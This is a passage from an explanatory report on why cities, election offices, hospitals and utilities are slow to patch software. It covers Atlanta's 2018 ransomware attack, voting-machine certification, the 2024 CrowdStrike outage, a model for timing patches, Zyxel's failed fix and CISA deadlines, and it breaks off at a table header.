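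In August 2026 Franklin announced that it would pay five security companies to monitor utilities serving fewer than 10,000 people, Cybersecurity Dive reported. If the software detects an attack or a vulnerability, the company alerts the utility, which can fix the problem or ask for a volunteer. Monitoring could reach far more utilities than visits can, but somebody still has to read the alert. Braun described a utility with two employees, one of whom also ran the town's Fourth of July parade, and said "there's nobody to go do anything with it." The project has enough money for its current work but not for the tens of thousands of utilities it hopes to add, and Braun expects that the federal government will eventually have to pay.

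## Cities and counties: Atlanta's unfixed audit and certified voting machines

City and county IT departments look after the computers used for police records, courts, tax bills and elections. They can patch most of these without asking anyone outside the government, yet Atlanta's staff had left serious vulnerabilities unfixed for a long time when ransomware hit the city in March 2018. For voting equipment, many states let counties use only versions that a laboratory has tested and officials have approved, so a county may have to wait months for permission to install a patch.

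### What Atlanta's auditors found

Atlanta wanted certification under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. The city auditor's office reviewed the city's readiness and reported in January 2018 that it would fail. Some policies were missing or out of date. Many security processes were "ad hoc or undocumented", at least partly for lack of resources, according to a passage quoted in *Atlanta's recovery highlights the costly mistake of being unprepared* (2018).

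The auditors also found thousands of vulnerabilities. Severe ones had existed for so long that the responsible departments had "essentially become complacent" and no longer took action, according to CBS News' *Atlanta was warned about vulnerabilities months before cyberattack, audit shows*. City leaders saw the findings in the summer of 2017, more than six months before the attack.

The auditors blamed the city as well as its technicians. They criticised Atlanta for leaving its IT staff without the tools, money and time to analyse and fix the systems, according to the trade publication MSSP Alert. If new vulnerabilities arrive as fast as an under-resourced team can fix old ones, the list never gets shorter, and staff can easily stop treating it as work they are expected to finish.

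Some specific problems went unfixed even when staff discussed them. The Washington Times (2018) describes leaked emails that warned city employees several times, over eight months from June 2017, about a device used to broadcast council meetings. The emails passed between the IT department, the council's staff and the city clerk's office, so it may have been unclear who was responsible for acting.

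The ransomware, called SamSam, struck on 22 March 2018. Officials first thought it had affected about 20% of the city's software, none of it critical. In June the head of the IT department said it had fully or partly disabled more than a third of the city's 424 programs. Nearly 30% of the affected programs were "mission critical" and supported services such as the police and courts, according to *Atlanta officials reveal worsening effects of cyber attack* (Dissent, 2018), which summarised a Reuters report. That comes to at least 40 critical programs.

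Foresite's *Atlanta’s multi-million dollar cyber attack was predicted* puts the city's spending on investigation, repairs and outside help at almost $3 million. This is an early figure, so it probably leaves out much of the cost of rebuilding.

### Whether attackers used the flaws in the audit

No public account seems to link the attackers' entry to a specific flaw in the audit. SamSam typically got into networks through software that its owners had not updated, according to Scientific American's *Urban Bungle*. Core Security's *Ransomware Hits the City of Atlanta* describes two methods that the SamSam attackers used. One relied on a tool that searched for unpatched servers running JBoss, a platform for business applications, and a patch would have blocked it. The other relied on a tool that helped the attackers exploit weak passwords and take control of more of the network, which a patch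 would not have prevented.

Atlanta had also exposed many services to the internet, including remote-access gateways and file servers, according to Wordfence's *PSA*. Many of the servers ran SMBv1, the old Windows file-sharing system that WannaCry had exploited ten months earlier. They may still have had Microsoft's patch, since a patched machine can run SMBv1.

The audit is therefore good evidence that Atlanta could not keep up with its vulnerabilities, but weak evidence that patching them would have stopped this attack. The city was already installing new security features when the attack came, but city auditor Amanda Noble said a lack of resources had slowed the work.

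### Why cities can buy systems but not maintain them

Suppose a city's tax office depends on a server whose maker no longer supports it. The IT director asks for money to replace it in the annual budget, usually months before the financial year begins. The request competes with road repairs and police pay, and the council may cut it. If a serious flaw becomes public just after the council has voted, the director has to take money from something else, ask the council to amend the budget, or wait for the next one.

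Once funding is available, a large purchase normally has to go through a public tender. Staff specify what the system must do, publish the request, wait for bids and score them. The council then approves the winner, and a losing company may challenge the decision. These steps protect taxpayers from favouritism and inflated prices, but they can easily take a year.

The resulting contract may last ten years or more. If it doesn't say who must supply and install security patches, the city may have to pay extra for them until the contract ends. A city can ask for the same security terms as a hospital buying a scanner, but it has to put them in the tender, before it sees any bids.

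Upkeep is harder to fund than a new system. A city can often pay for new equipment with a grant or by borrowing, because it will use the equipment for years, but it usually has to pay the people who patch it from its annual operating budget. Voters may also notice a new system but not a patch. After the attack, Atlanta's mayor said elected officials tend to focus on "things people see".

Voting equipment shows clearly how uneven public funding affects technology. According to the Election Assistance Commission's *The Road to Widespread Deployment of Next Generation VVSG 2.0-Certified Voting Systems* (2026), Congress provided $3.65 billion for elections in the years after 2002 and authorised another $1.205 billion from 2018 to 2020. Equipment purchases rose both times and fell in between. State and local officials said they could not plan replacements around the age of their machines because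 they did not know when more money would come.

A grant also pays for only part of the cost. Over a voting system's life, annual fees for support, maintenance and software licences can match or exceed the purchase price. Some makers now offer leases or instalment plans, which spread the cost but require the county to find money every year.

Larger jurisdictions do not have newer voting equipment on average. A big county has more money, but it also has more machines to replace.

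Louisiana shows how long it can take to buy new voting machines. The state chose a supplier in 2018, but the governor cancelled the contract after the chief procurement officer said the secretary of state's office had broken the bidding rules. In 2021 a new law required the state to assess systems against certification standards before it invited bids. When the commission reported in 2026, Louisiana was still testing six systems from companies that intended to bid. The secretary of state said it was "impossible to find parts" for the old machines.

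### New attacks and less federal help

Attackers have continued to hit state and local governments. In July 2025 an attack on St. Paul, Minnesota, led the governor to send in the National Guard's cyber specialists. In August, ransomware disrupted services across Nevada's state government. The state's review traced the break-in to an employee who downloaded a tampered copy of an administration tool from a fake website, a mistake that a security patch would not have prevented.

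Local governments also lost a source of free help in 2025. The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), run by the non-profit Center for Internet Security, warns state and local governments about threats and helps them respond to attacks. It relied largely on federal money for about two decades. CISA ended its funding agreement on 30 September 2025, and MS-ISAC began charging its members. A similar centre for election offices had lost its federal money earlier that year.

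MS-ISAC's warnings helped small governments decide what to patch first. It did not install patches on its members' machines, so losing it would not directly slow installation. A county that wants to keep receiving the warnings now has to pay the fee from its operating budget, and one that drops out has to sort through the growing number of vulnerabilities with less help.

### How a voting system gets certified

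A voting system includes the scanners that count paper ballots, the devices that help voters mark them, and the computers on which officials design ballots and add up results. The Election Assistance Commission (EAC), a federal agency, certifies the whole system in a stated configuration, which includes the operating system. Under the EAC's *Voting System Testing and Certification Program Manual Version 3.0*, a certificate does not cover a component used outside that configuration.

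Federal law does not require states to use certified systems. But many states have made federal testing or certification part of their own laws, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Standards and Guidelines for Voting Systems*.

To get a new voting system certified, its maker applies to the U.S. Election Assistance Commission (EAC) and hires an accredited private laboratory. The laboratory writes a test plan, which the EAC must approve, and then checks the system against about 1,200 requirements. Because several parts may have to meet the same requirement, this can take 6,000 to 8,000 tests. Testing one recent system, Hart InterCivic's Verity Vanguard, took more than 6,000 hours of laboratory staff time. Makers typically pay about $1 million for the testing.

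At the end, the maker supplies a "trusted build", a copy of the software compiled under controlled conditions. It comes with a hash, a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. Officials can use these hashes to check a machine before and after an election. The Election Assistance Commission says they must be able to verify that the equipment is "unmodified from its EAC certified version".

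States may then do their own tests. Texas charges makers $3,000 per component, has a panel of examiners inspect the system and holds public hearings. Several state officials told the EAC that their state's process can add months or even a year.

Makers may also have to wait for a laboratory. Clear Ballot, which makes voting systems, says that there are only two accredited laboratories and that each maker can have only one federal certification campaign under test at a time. If a maker is already testing a new product, a large security change might have to wait until that testing finishes.

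### How a Windows patch gets approved

A Windows security patch replaces files in the configuration the laboratory tested, so the county cannot turn on automatic updates as it would on an office computer. If the maker supplies a change without approval, the EAC can decertify the system and suspend the maker from the programme. The manual provides three routes for making a change.

| Route | Changes that qualify | Testing | Approval |
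|---|---|---|---|
| Minor change | A change to one part of the software that does not affect vote counting, accuracy or the overall configuration, or make security worse | Usually less than about 100 hours of laboratory work | The laboratory endorses it and the EAC approves it in writing |
| Modification | A larger change that does not add or remove components | The changed parts, everything they affect and the system as a whole | The EAC issues a new certificate |
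| Emergency waiver | A change without which officials cannot use the system in an imminent federal election | As much as time allows, with the rest afterwards | The EAC allows it temporarily, until 60 days after the election |

Until November 2019, the Election Assistance Commission (EAC) used the minor route mainly for hardware and treated any change that needed laboratory testing as a modification. The EAC's *NOC 19-01* (2019) extended the route to small software changes because security threats were changing quickly.

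Most operating-system patches should qualify as long as the voting software still works the same way, but a patch to the vote-counting code does not, even if it changes only one line. The flaws that could do the most harm to an election may therefore take the longest to fix.

The emergency waiver would not help with most security patches either, because the maker has to show that the system cannot be used without the change, and a scanner with a security flaw can still count ballots. The state's chief election official must also support the request. Makers can apply up to five days before an election, but the EAC has five business days to respond, so its answer to a last-minute request could arrive after the vote.

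### The end of Windows 7

Microsoft planned to end support for Windows 7 on 14 January 2020. In July 2019 the Associated Press' *New Election Systems Use Vulnerable Software* reported that the vast majority of 10,000 US election jurisdictions used Windows 7 or an older operating system to prepare ballots, program voting machines or report results. Moving to a newer version of Windows required certifying the system again, which often took at least a year and cost six figures.

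Some of the affected equipment was new. Pennsylvania had told its counties to replace their voting systems to make the 2020 election more secure. Nearly 60% of them had acted, helped by $14.15 million of mostly federal money, but many of the new systems ran on Windows 7. CDT (2019), a non-profit that works on technology policy, told the EAC that this "should have come as a surprise to no one".

The voting machine makers had kept certifying systems with old software. Election Systems & Software (ES&S), the largest, had certified a Windows 7 system only four months earlier. Hart's latest system used a version of Windows that Microsoft would stop supporting on 13 October 2020, three weeks before the presidential election.

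The EAC refused to decertify the affected systems. Its commissioners told Congress that a new system running unsupported software would fail certification, but that decertifying an existing one would disrupt manufacturers, election offices and voters. They also said that no rule specified how many years of support an operating system must have left when a voting system is certified, according to CyberScoop's *Election commission says it won’t de-certify voting systems running old versions*.

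The number of jurisdictions overstates the danger. In Wisconsin, 30 counties had ES&S systems based on Windows 7, but the Wisconsin Elections Commission said only the laptop used to manage elections ran it, not the ballot scanners or accessible voting devices. An attacker who controlled the laptop might still have been able to interfere with how the other machines were set up.

Microsoft at first planned to charge for further Windows 7 patches. In September 2019 it announced in *Extending free Windows 7 security updates to voting systems* (2019) that certified voting systems would get them free through the end of 2020. This removed an obstacle for election officials, who had feared they could not afford the patches, as the Election Assistance Commission's *EAC Commissioners Praise Microsoft Support for Election Officials* (2019) acknowledged. But CyberScoop noted that someone still had to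 install each patch and test that it did not disrupt the voting system.

Counties that moved to Windows 10 also had to wait for security fixes. ES&S won certification for a Windows 10 system, EVS 6.1.0.0. Then, on the day support for Windows 7 ended, CISA issued an alert about critical flaws in Windows 10. When customers asked what to do, ES&S replied "Nothing yet" in its *Windows 10 Patch FAQ*, because it was still testing the patch and seeking the EAC's approval. The flaw did not affect systems running Windows 7.

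Later that year Clear Ballot used the new minor-change route for two Windows updates. The Election Assistance Commission approved them on 27 August 2020, 68 days before the presidential election, according to its *SW7679*. Microsoft had published the security update in May, so counties could not use it for about three and a half months.

Certification may not have been the only cause. Clear Ballot's systems ran a version of Windows 10 that no longer received ordinary updates, according to the Election Assistance Commission's *ECO Analysis Form CBG ED 20-02*. The company needed a special patch before it could install any updates, and the public record does not show how long it spent preparing one.

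### How long approval takes in 2026

The Election Assistance Commission (EAC) can now approve some changes very quickly. ES&S submitted a change to several of its devices on 15 July 2026, and the EAC approved it the same day, according to the commission's *ESS 1212*. On 8 October, 26 days before the midterm elections, the EAC approved a minor software change to a Hart system to make its handling of certain ballots comply with Texas law. These dates do not show how long the makers and laboratories had already spent on the changes.

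Larger changes take much longer. Hart applied to certify Verity Vanguard 1.1 on 7 August 2025. The Election Assistance Commission accepted the application on 20 November and certified the system on 26 June 2026, 323 days after Hart applied. The commission noted in its August bulletin that this was a modification of an already certified system. It probably changed far more than a security patch would, so 323 days is not a typical wait for a patch. But it suggests how long the wait could be if a laboratory decides that a patch is too big to count as minor.

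Under the newest federal voting standard, a voting system's encryption software must have passed a separate security review run by the US and Canadian governments. This approval normally lasts five years, and in June the US Election Assistance Commission (EAC) clarified that it must still be active when the EAC certifies the system. A patched version of the encryption software may need another review. The EAC is allowing case-by-case exceptions for some older encryption software until 1 January 2027.

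A voting system can stay certified after its maker stops supporting it. In autumn 2025 the Election Assistance Commission (EAC) began reviewing equipment that ran obsolete commercial software, and Democracy Docket's *Is a Key Federal Elections Panel Doing Trump's Bidding on Voting Machines?* warned that withdrawing certificates could disrupt the 2026 midterms. Under the policy that followed, *NOC 26-01* (Election Assistance Commission, 2026), the EAC withdraws a certificate only when the maker has stopped supporting the system and nobody uses it in federal elections. In April the EAC proposed withdrawing certificates for a first group of systems that it said met both conditions (Election Assistance Commission, 2026).

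This avoids forcing a county to replace its machines just before an election. But a county can keep using an unsupported system for years, and the system's certificate doesn't show that security patches have stopped.

### Why officials do not want instant updates

A fast way to change voting software would also be useful to an attacker. Someone who broke into a manufacturer's update system could alter machines in hundreds of counties at once. Because ballots are secret, voters cannot look up how a machine counted their vote. Officials can catch a wrong total by auditing paper ballots, but only if they check enough of them. Even then, a discrepancy found after election day could damage confidence in the result.

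Unintentional errors in patches are also a danger. Many of the patches Team Atlanta reviewed passed their tests but changed what the program normally does. A patch like that might change how a ballot scanner reads a faint or partly filled mark, and poll workers might not notice.

The delay is risky because known flaws stay open while attackers study them. Christy McCormick, who chaired the EAC in 2019, said election systems are not supposed to be connected to the internet, but officials still have to transfer information between stages of an election. Attackers might use those transfers to get in. Certification also gave less protection than some officials believed. In 2019 makers were still certifying systems under standards written in 2005, and the Associated Press reported that the process included no cybersecurity check.

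The EAC has since added one, in which specialists try to break into the voting devices and vote-counting software of new systems. The maker must state that it has dealt with every critical flaw they find. The minor-change route is also a reasonable compromise, because it lets ordinary security patches through with limited testing while changes to vote counting get a full review.

### What a free, correct patch would change

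Suppose AI produced a correct patch for every known flaw within an hour and gave it to Atlanta and every election office for free. In 2018, Atlanta would have gained most on systems that had no fix, such as those whose makers had ended support. Patches for other systems would have joined a list of thousands that staff had stopped working through. To reduce the number of vulnerabilities, someone would still have had to install the patches, test the programs that depended on the patched systems and deal with any that broke. The city would also have needed to change weak passwords and take exposed services off the internet.

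Microsoft offered free Windows 7 patches for voting systems. This saved counties money, but they still depended on the systems' makers to test the patches and on officials to approve the changes. A patch written by AI would need the same testing and approval. AI could save more time by reducing the testing laboratory's work: it could prepare the test plan, run routine tests and document what had changed. The laboratory would still have to reach its own judgement, and after approval someone would have to install the patch and check each machine.

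Election offices could benefit sooner on the ordinary PCs they use for email and office work, which need no certification. In 2019 Microsoft urged the offices to upgrade these PCs. Staff could install a correct patch on them the same evening, but would have to wait for approval to patch the laptop used to program the voting machines.

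## When an update does the damage: CrowdStrike in July 2024

Hospital and utility staff who put off an update often fear that it will stop something they depend on. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike, a US security company, crashed millions of computers at once by sending out a faulty update for Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of attack. The update gave Falcon new patterns to look for and did not fix a vulnerability, but it arrived automatically, as many patches do, and a bad patch could fail in the same way.

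Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. The disruption was far wider than that share suggests because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services.

### Twenty-one fields and twenty values

CrowdStrike updates Falcon in two ways. It occasionally releases a new version of the sensor, the program that runs on each computer. It also sends small files of detection rules, called Rapid Response Content, so the sensor can recognise new attack methods without a new version.

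From February 2024, version 7.11 of the sensor could check how Windows programs pass messages to one another, a mechanism attackers sometimes abuse. Each rule for these checks had 21 fields, and the sensor was supposed to compare each field with a value from the computer. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the sensor supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed for almost five months because every earlier rule had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to look for the missing value.

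At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released a rule with a specific pattern in the 21st field. The sensor tried to read a 21st value, which was past the end of the list, in memory that it could not use. When an ordinary program makes this mistake, Windows closes it. But part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where the same mistake stops the whole computer.

An automatic checker had approved the new rule because it also assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values. CrowdStrike had stress-tested the first rule of this kind in March and released four without trouble. It relied on that record and the checker, and did not test the new rule in a working sensor. Such a test would probably have revealed the crash.

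### Why customers' own precautions failed

Many organisations avoid running the newest version of any program on important machines. Falcon let them choose the latest version of its sensor or either of the two before it. A hospital could put the latest version on a few office PCs and keep its emergency department's computers two versions behind.

However, CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) makes clear that these settings covered only the sensor. Detection rules went to every customer at the same time. The emergency department's computers would have received the faulty rule along with the office PCs if their older sensor was version 7.11 or later.

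CrowdStrike also tested new versions of its sensor software on its own computers and then on early adopters, but it did not test detection rules this way. It had some reason to treat rules differently, since a rule against a new attack is most useful in the first hours. But a faulty rule can crash a computer just as a faulty program can, and customers had no way to delay one.

### Why staff had to visit the machines

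CrowdStrike withdrew the rule at 05:27, after 78 minutes. Computers that connected later were unaffected. Those that had already crashed usually could not download the correction, because the faulty file was still on the disk and Falcon, which starts early when Windows loads, crashed them again first.

The repair only required deleting one file and restarting the computer. Microsoft's *KB5042429* (2024) describes a tool that did most of this from a USB stick, but a technician still had to plug the stick into each machine, press a key during startup and choose to start from the stick. If the disk was encrypted with BitLocker, Windows' built-in encryption, the technician might also have to type in that machine's recovery key. The outage left some organisations unable to access their keys, according to TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers*.

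Administrators could repair virtual servers remotely. They could also start physical machines over the network, but only from a repair server on the same part of the network, and someone might first have to change each machine's settings.

If a hospital had 5,000 crashed PCs and each took 10 minutes to fix, including the walk to the next one, the work would take about 830 hours, or nearly 17 hours each for 50 people. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the crash.

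### What happened at US hospitals

The best measurement of the effect on hospitals came from a project that researchers at the University of California, San Diego, had already set up to detect ransomware. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,232 US hospitals that use records software from Epic, a large supplier. Every three hours, the researchers' system checked how many of the hospitals' internet addresses responded, and it counted a disruption when the number fell at least two standard deviations below normal. A second scan, every two and a half hours, tested the web connections that other programs use to request patient records.

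Immediately after the update, 759 of the hospitals (34.0%) showed a disruption. Address scans alone identified 460 of them, records scans alone identified 206, and both methods identified the other 93. The researchers then looked up what each of 1,098 affected services did.

| Type of service | Number | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient-facing | 239 | 21.8% | Patient records, medical images, fetal monitoring |
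| Operational | 169 | 15.4% | Staff schedules, billing |
| Research | 58 | 5.3% | Clinical trial databases |
| Not relevant or unknown | 631 | 57.5% | Test systems, donation pages |

Most outages were short, with a median of 5.1 hours for the records connections. In the address scans, 58.1% recovered within six hours and 7.8% took more than 48. The paper describes these percentages as shares of services, but they fit the 553 hospitals that the scans flagged.

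CrowdStrike called the study "junk science" in a statement to Becker's Hospital Review (*CrowdStrike crash disrupted digital services at 750+ US hospitals*). It objected that the researchers had not checked whether the affected systems ran Windows or Falcon, and had ignored an unrelated outage of Microsoft's Azure cloud service at about the same time.

The objection casts more doubt on what caused the disruption than on whether it happened. The records connections had 128 outages on 19 July, compared with an average of 6 a day in the two weeks before. But the scans cannot distinguish hospitals disrupted by Falcon from those disrupted by Azure. They also missed many systems behind firewalls, and the researchers did not ask the hospitals what had failed or whether any patient came to harm. The 34% is therefore a rough estimate of visible disruption at hospitals using Epic, and the share that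 CrowdStrike caused could be higher or lower.

### When to install a patch

If installing an update at once can cause this much trouble, waiting may be sensible. *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie, Arnold and colleagues, 2002) proposed a way to decide how long to wait. The risk of a bad patch falls over time as other people install it and discover its faults, but the risk of a break-in rises as more attackers learn to exploit the flaw.

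The expected cost of installing a patch on day *d* can then be written as:

*C*(*d*) = *F*(*d*) × *B* + *A*(*d*) × *L* + *I*

Here *F*(*d*) is the chance that a patch installed on day *d* is faulty, and *B* is the cost of recovering from it. *A*(*d*) is the chance that an attacker gets in before day *d*, and *L* is the cost of the break-in. *I* is the cost of installation, which is the same on any day and so doesn't affect which day is best.

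To estimate *F*, Beattie and colleagues looked up 136 vulnerabilities from 1999 to 2001. Twenty-four never had a patch. Software makers patched the other 112 and later revised or withdrew 20 of those patches (18%). Half of the 20 faults came to light within 17.5 days, but one took 500 days. Three of the replacement patches were also faulty.

The researchers could not estimate *A*, because it depends on the site and few victims reported break-ins. They noticed that the rate at which people discovered faulty patches fell after about 10 days and again after about 30, and suggested installing patches at one of those points. This advice is based on how quickly people found faulty patches two decades ago and does not account for how quickly attackers act now. Twenty faulty patches are also too few to establish those two points with much confidence.

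### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A hospital is deciding when to patch a group of office computers. The patch has a 5% chance of being faulty, and other users discover half of the remaining faults each week. Installing a faulty patch would cost $200,000. Attacks begin on day 14 and spread as more attackers get the tools, so the chance of a break-in is 0.001% times the square of the number of days since attacks began. A break-in would cost $2 million.

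Leaving out installation, the expected cost in dollars is:

*C*(*d*) = 10,000 × 2^(−*d*/7) + 20 × (*d* − 14)²

The second part is zero until day 14.

| Day of installation | Expected cost of a bad patch | Expected cost of a break-in | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| 7 | $5,000 | $0 | $5,000 |
| 14 | $2,500 | $0 | $2,500 |
| 18 | $1,682 | $320 | $2,002 |
| 21 | $1,250 | $980 | $2,230 |
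| 28 | $625 | $3,920 | $4,545 |

The total expected cost is lowest on day 18. Waiting from day 17 to day 18 lowers the expected cost of a bad patch by $175 and raises that of a break-in by $140. Waiting until day 19 lowers the bad-patch cost by another $159 but raises the break-in cost by $180.

Beattie and colleagues recommended a slightly different rule, which is to install the patch on the first day when the expected cost of patching is no higher than the expected cost of leaving the machine unpatched. They said that this minimises the total risk. In this example the two costs are equal on day 22, when the total is about $2,400, so under this rule the hospital would wait four days too long. The total is lowest when one more day of waiting adds as much risk as it removes, which is not necessarily when the two costs are equal.

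If attacks begin on day 1 instead of day 14, the hospital should install the patch on day 10, because each day of waiting adds more risk. If attacks begin on day 14 but the patch has a 20% chance of being faulty, each day of waiting removes more risk, and the hospital should wait until day 24.

| | 5% chance of a faulty patch | 20% chance of a faulty patch |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks begin on day 14 | Day 18, about $2,000 | Day 24, about $5,700 |
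| Attacks begin on day 1 | Day 10, about $5,300 | Day 18, about $12,500 |

When both changes happen together, the best date is again day 18, but the expected cost is more than six times as high. AI could plausibly cause both, by helping attackers exploit flaws sooner and by producing patches with mistakes like those that Team Atlanta found. Changing how long the hospital waits would reduce that cost only a little. The hospital would gain more from better-tested patches, which are safer to install and worth installing sooner.

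The best date to install a patch also depends on the machine. If attackers were ten times as likely to get into an internet-facing gateway, and attacks began on day 1, the best date for a patch with a 5% fault rate would be day 3. A radiotherapy machine on an isolated network might justify a much longer wait, as an isolated relay can. A hospital that sets one deadline for all its machines will therefore patch some too late and others too early.

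A cyberattack usually harms a hospital more than a faulty update does. When an attack forces hospitals to work without their normal systems, the disruption lasts more than 24 days on average and costs $10 million, according to figures cited in *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, an article on the CrowdStrike incident. Most of the outages that Tully and colleagues measured ended the same day. But this comparison doesn't account for how often each happens. Staff may see small problems after updates every month without ever experiencing a serious attack.

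Memory may also mislead them. In a mailing-list post about the 2002 research, co-author Adam Shostack observed that administrators remember bad patches but don't notice good ones. Even so, Beattie and colleagues argued that an administrator who waits may be choosing rationally rather than neglecting the job. They also admitted that their advice would work much less well if everyone followed it, because someone has to install a patch early for others to learn whether it is safe.

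### The Zyxel patch that left switches open

The model assumes that the patch works, but in 2026 owners of Zyxel's GS1900 network switches, which connect the computers in an office, installed a patch and were still open to attack.

Zyxel published the patch on 16 June and advised customers to install it "for optimal protection". On 21 September the security company GreyNoise reported that an attacker had broken into 996 of the switches in 48 countries and copied their settings and administrator passwords in scrambled form. CISA added the flaw to its KEV catalogue the same day, with a deadline of 24 September, according to CIRCL's *CVE-2026-7273 (GCVE-0-2026-7273)*. In its *Zyxel security advisory (AV26-603)* (2026), the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security also told users that day to apply the necessary updates, the only available ones being from June.

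The firmware security company Binarly had meanwhile found a copy of the attack program on a server the attacker used. It tested the program on all ten firmware releases that contained the June patch, and the attack worked on every one. Mascellino (2026), in *Zyxel Switch Patch Missed Flaw Behind Wave of Attacks*, explains that Zyxel had added a safety check, but the switch ran it only after copying the attacker's data into memory, which was too late to prevent the damage.

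Binarly told Zyxel on 29 September, and Zyxel released a working fix on 22 October. A customer who installed the June patch the day it came out was therefore exposed for another 128 days. Customers who rushed to meet CISA's deadline were still exposed for four weeks after it.

Binarly offered two explanations for why patched switches remained open to attack. Zyxel may have tried to fix this flaw in June and failed, or it may have fixed a different one, in which case CISA had linked the attacks to the wrong CVE. Zorz (2026), in *Patched Zyxel GS1900 switches remained open to in-the-wild exploit (CVE-2026-107441)*, favours the second explanation.

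The companies also disagree about how dangerous the flaw is. Zyxel rates it 8.8 out of ten and says an attacker has to be on the local network, while Binarly rates it 9.8 and says the attacker only needs to reach the switch's management page. The attacks in 48 countries are easier to explain if many owners had left that page open to the internet.

Staff had little chance of spotting the problem, because the switches worked normally and a scanner that compared version numbers with the June advisory would have listed them as fixed. Binarly found the mistake by running the real attack against the patched firmware on simulated switches, which it set up with AI's help. Binarly also believes the attacker used AI to write the attack program. A hospital can't easily repeat this test for every product it owns, but it can ask a supplier whether anyone tried the known attack on the patched version.

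### Staged rollout and rollback

After the July crash, CrowdStrike began releasing detection rules in stages and let customers choose when and where to receive them. In a staged rollout, a few computers, often called canaries, get the update first. If they keep working for a set time, the update goes to a larger group, or ring, and then to the next ring. If something goes wrong, staff stop the rollout and return the affected machines to the old version, a step called a rollback.

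Suppose a county with 2,000 office PCs installs each update on 20 of them first. If an update crashes every machine, as the Falcon rule could, the county loses 20 PCs instead of all 2,000. A small first group is less likely to reveal a rare fault. If an update breaks one PC in 500, the chance that at least one PC in the group fails is only about 4% with 20 PCs, compared with about 33% with 200. But a fault that rare would break only about four PCs even if the county updated them all.

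The first group of machines to get a patch also has to resemble the rest. An IT department that tests patches only on its own laptops won't find out that a patch breaks the program in the county courthouse. Each stage takes time, and the machines in the last group stay vulnerable until the patch reaches them. When attacks have already started, the county can shorten the stages to hours, but it will then miss faults that take days to appear.

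Rollback has limits too. A computer that won't start can't receive a command to restore the old version, so most of the machines that had already crashed were not fixed when CrowdStrike withdrew the rule. Rolling back a security patch also brings back the vulnerability it fixed. And if an upgrade has changed a database's format, as a new version of a records system may, staff have to restore a backup and could lose whatever doctors have entered since the upgrade.

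Office PCs suit this method because they are numerous and similar, and users soon complain if one stops working. Someone whose PC fails can usually borrow another. A small hospital with one CT scanner has no other scanner to test the update on first. If the update disables it, the hospital has to send patients elsewhere for scans.

A utility with many identical relays can update a few substations first. But a relay may go months without having to disconnect a line, so the utility learns little from waiting between stages unless engineers test the updated relays with simulated faults. Rolling back the update may also require another planned outage.

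The scanner's maker can stage an update better than the hospital can, because it can see the same model at hundreds of sites. It could start with hospitals that have two scanners and have agreed to go first, then share the results before it updates hospitals with only one. At those hospitals, a technician could copy the scanner's disk before the update and check test images afterwards. If the images were wrong, the technician could restore the old software that day, and the hospital would have to isolate the scanner on its network until the maker corrected the patch.

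## Attempts to speed institutions up: deadlines, automation, hosting and shielding

Governments and software suppliers have tried to protect machines sooner in four ways: setting deadlines for installing fixes, automating testing and installation, moving software onto servers the supplier maintains, and shielding vulnerable machines until the fix is installed. The best evidence concerns deadlines, because US federal agencies have had to meet them since 2021 and most other organisations have not.

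### The KEV deadlines

In November 2021 CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to fix every vulnerability in its KEV catalogue by a set date. Other organisations can follow the same dates but don't have to. Bitsight's *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) found that most flaws listed since the spring of 2022 had a three-week deadline, and a few had one week or six months. Agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

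The deadline runs from the day CISA lists a flaw, which can be long after the fix comes out. The typical flaw with a three-week deadline had been public for about ten months when CISA listed it. An agency could therefore meet the deadline after leaving a machine open to attack for most of a year.

Edwards used scans of more than a million organisations' internet-facing systems to check who met the deadlines. On average, federal agencies fixed 63% more of the flaws on time than other organisations did, a difference of about 15 percentage points. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies fixed only 53.6% on time, and other organisations 34.2%. The scans could detect only about a fifth of the flaws in the catalogue, and they almost never detected software on staff PCs.

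### Whether the order caused the difference

Federal agencies differ from other organisations in more than their legal duties. Many are large, and Edwards found that larger organisations fix KEV vulnerabilities faster, probably because they keep better records of their equipment and have clearer plans for patching it. The comparison groups all other organisations together, including small firms with no security staff. It would be fairer to compare each agency with organisations of similar size.

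Agencies also had deadlines before the KEV catalogue existed, under a 2019 CISA directive on fixing flaws in internet-facing systems, which are the only systems Bitsight can see. Some of the agencies' lead may therefore predate the 2021 order.

Organisations with no legal duty to fix KEV vulnerabilities also give them priority. Across all the organisations in the study, the median critical KEV flaw disappeared 2.6 times as fast as the median critical flaw outside the catalogue. News of attacks may explain part of this, but the catalogue probably also helps busy teams decide what to fix first. If so, the order also sped up fixes at the organisations that Edwards compared with the agencies, and the comparison would understate the order's effect.

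There is some evidence that the duty matters. State and local governments, which the order does not bind, seem to have been slower than federal agencies in the same data. Public budgets and purchasing rules can't easily explain the difference because both groups have them, though federal agencies generally have more money and staff.

The order probably helped, but by less than the full 15 points. Bitsight could test this by checking how far ahead agencies are on flaws outside the catalogue. If they are just as far ahead on those, the KEV deadlines are probably not the main reason for their lead.

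### Three days, or the next upgrade

On 10 June 2026 CISA replaced the old deadlines with a system based on risk. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) cites attackers' use of AI as one reason for the change, because it may leave agencies less time between the release of a patch and the first attack. For each flaw, agencies must ask whether it is in the KEV catalogue, whether people on the internet can reach the affected machine, whether an attacker can automate the whole attack, and whether the attacker would gain full or only partial control of the machine.

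The table rearranges the 16 possible answers in *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide from the US security research centre CERT/CC.

| Reachable from the internet | Attack can be automated | Attacker's control | Deadline if in KEV | Deadline if not in KEV |
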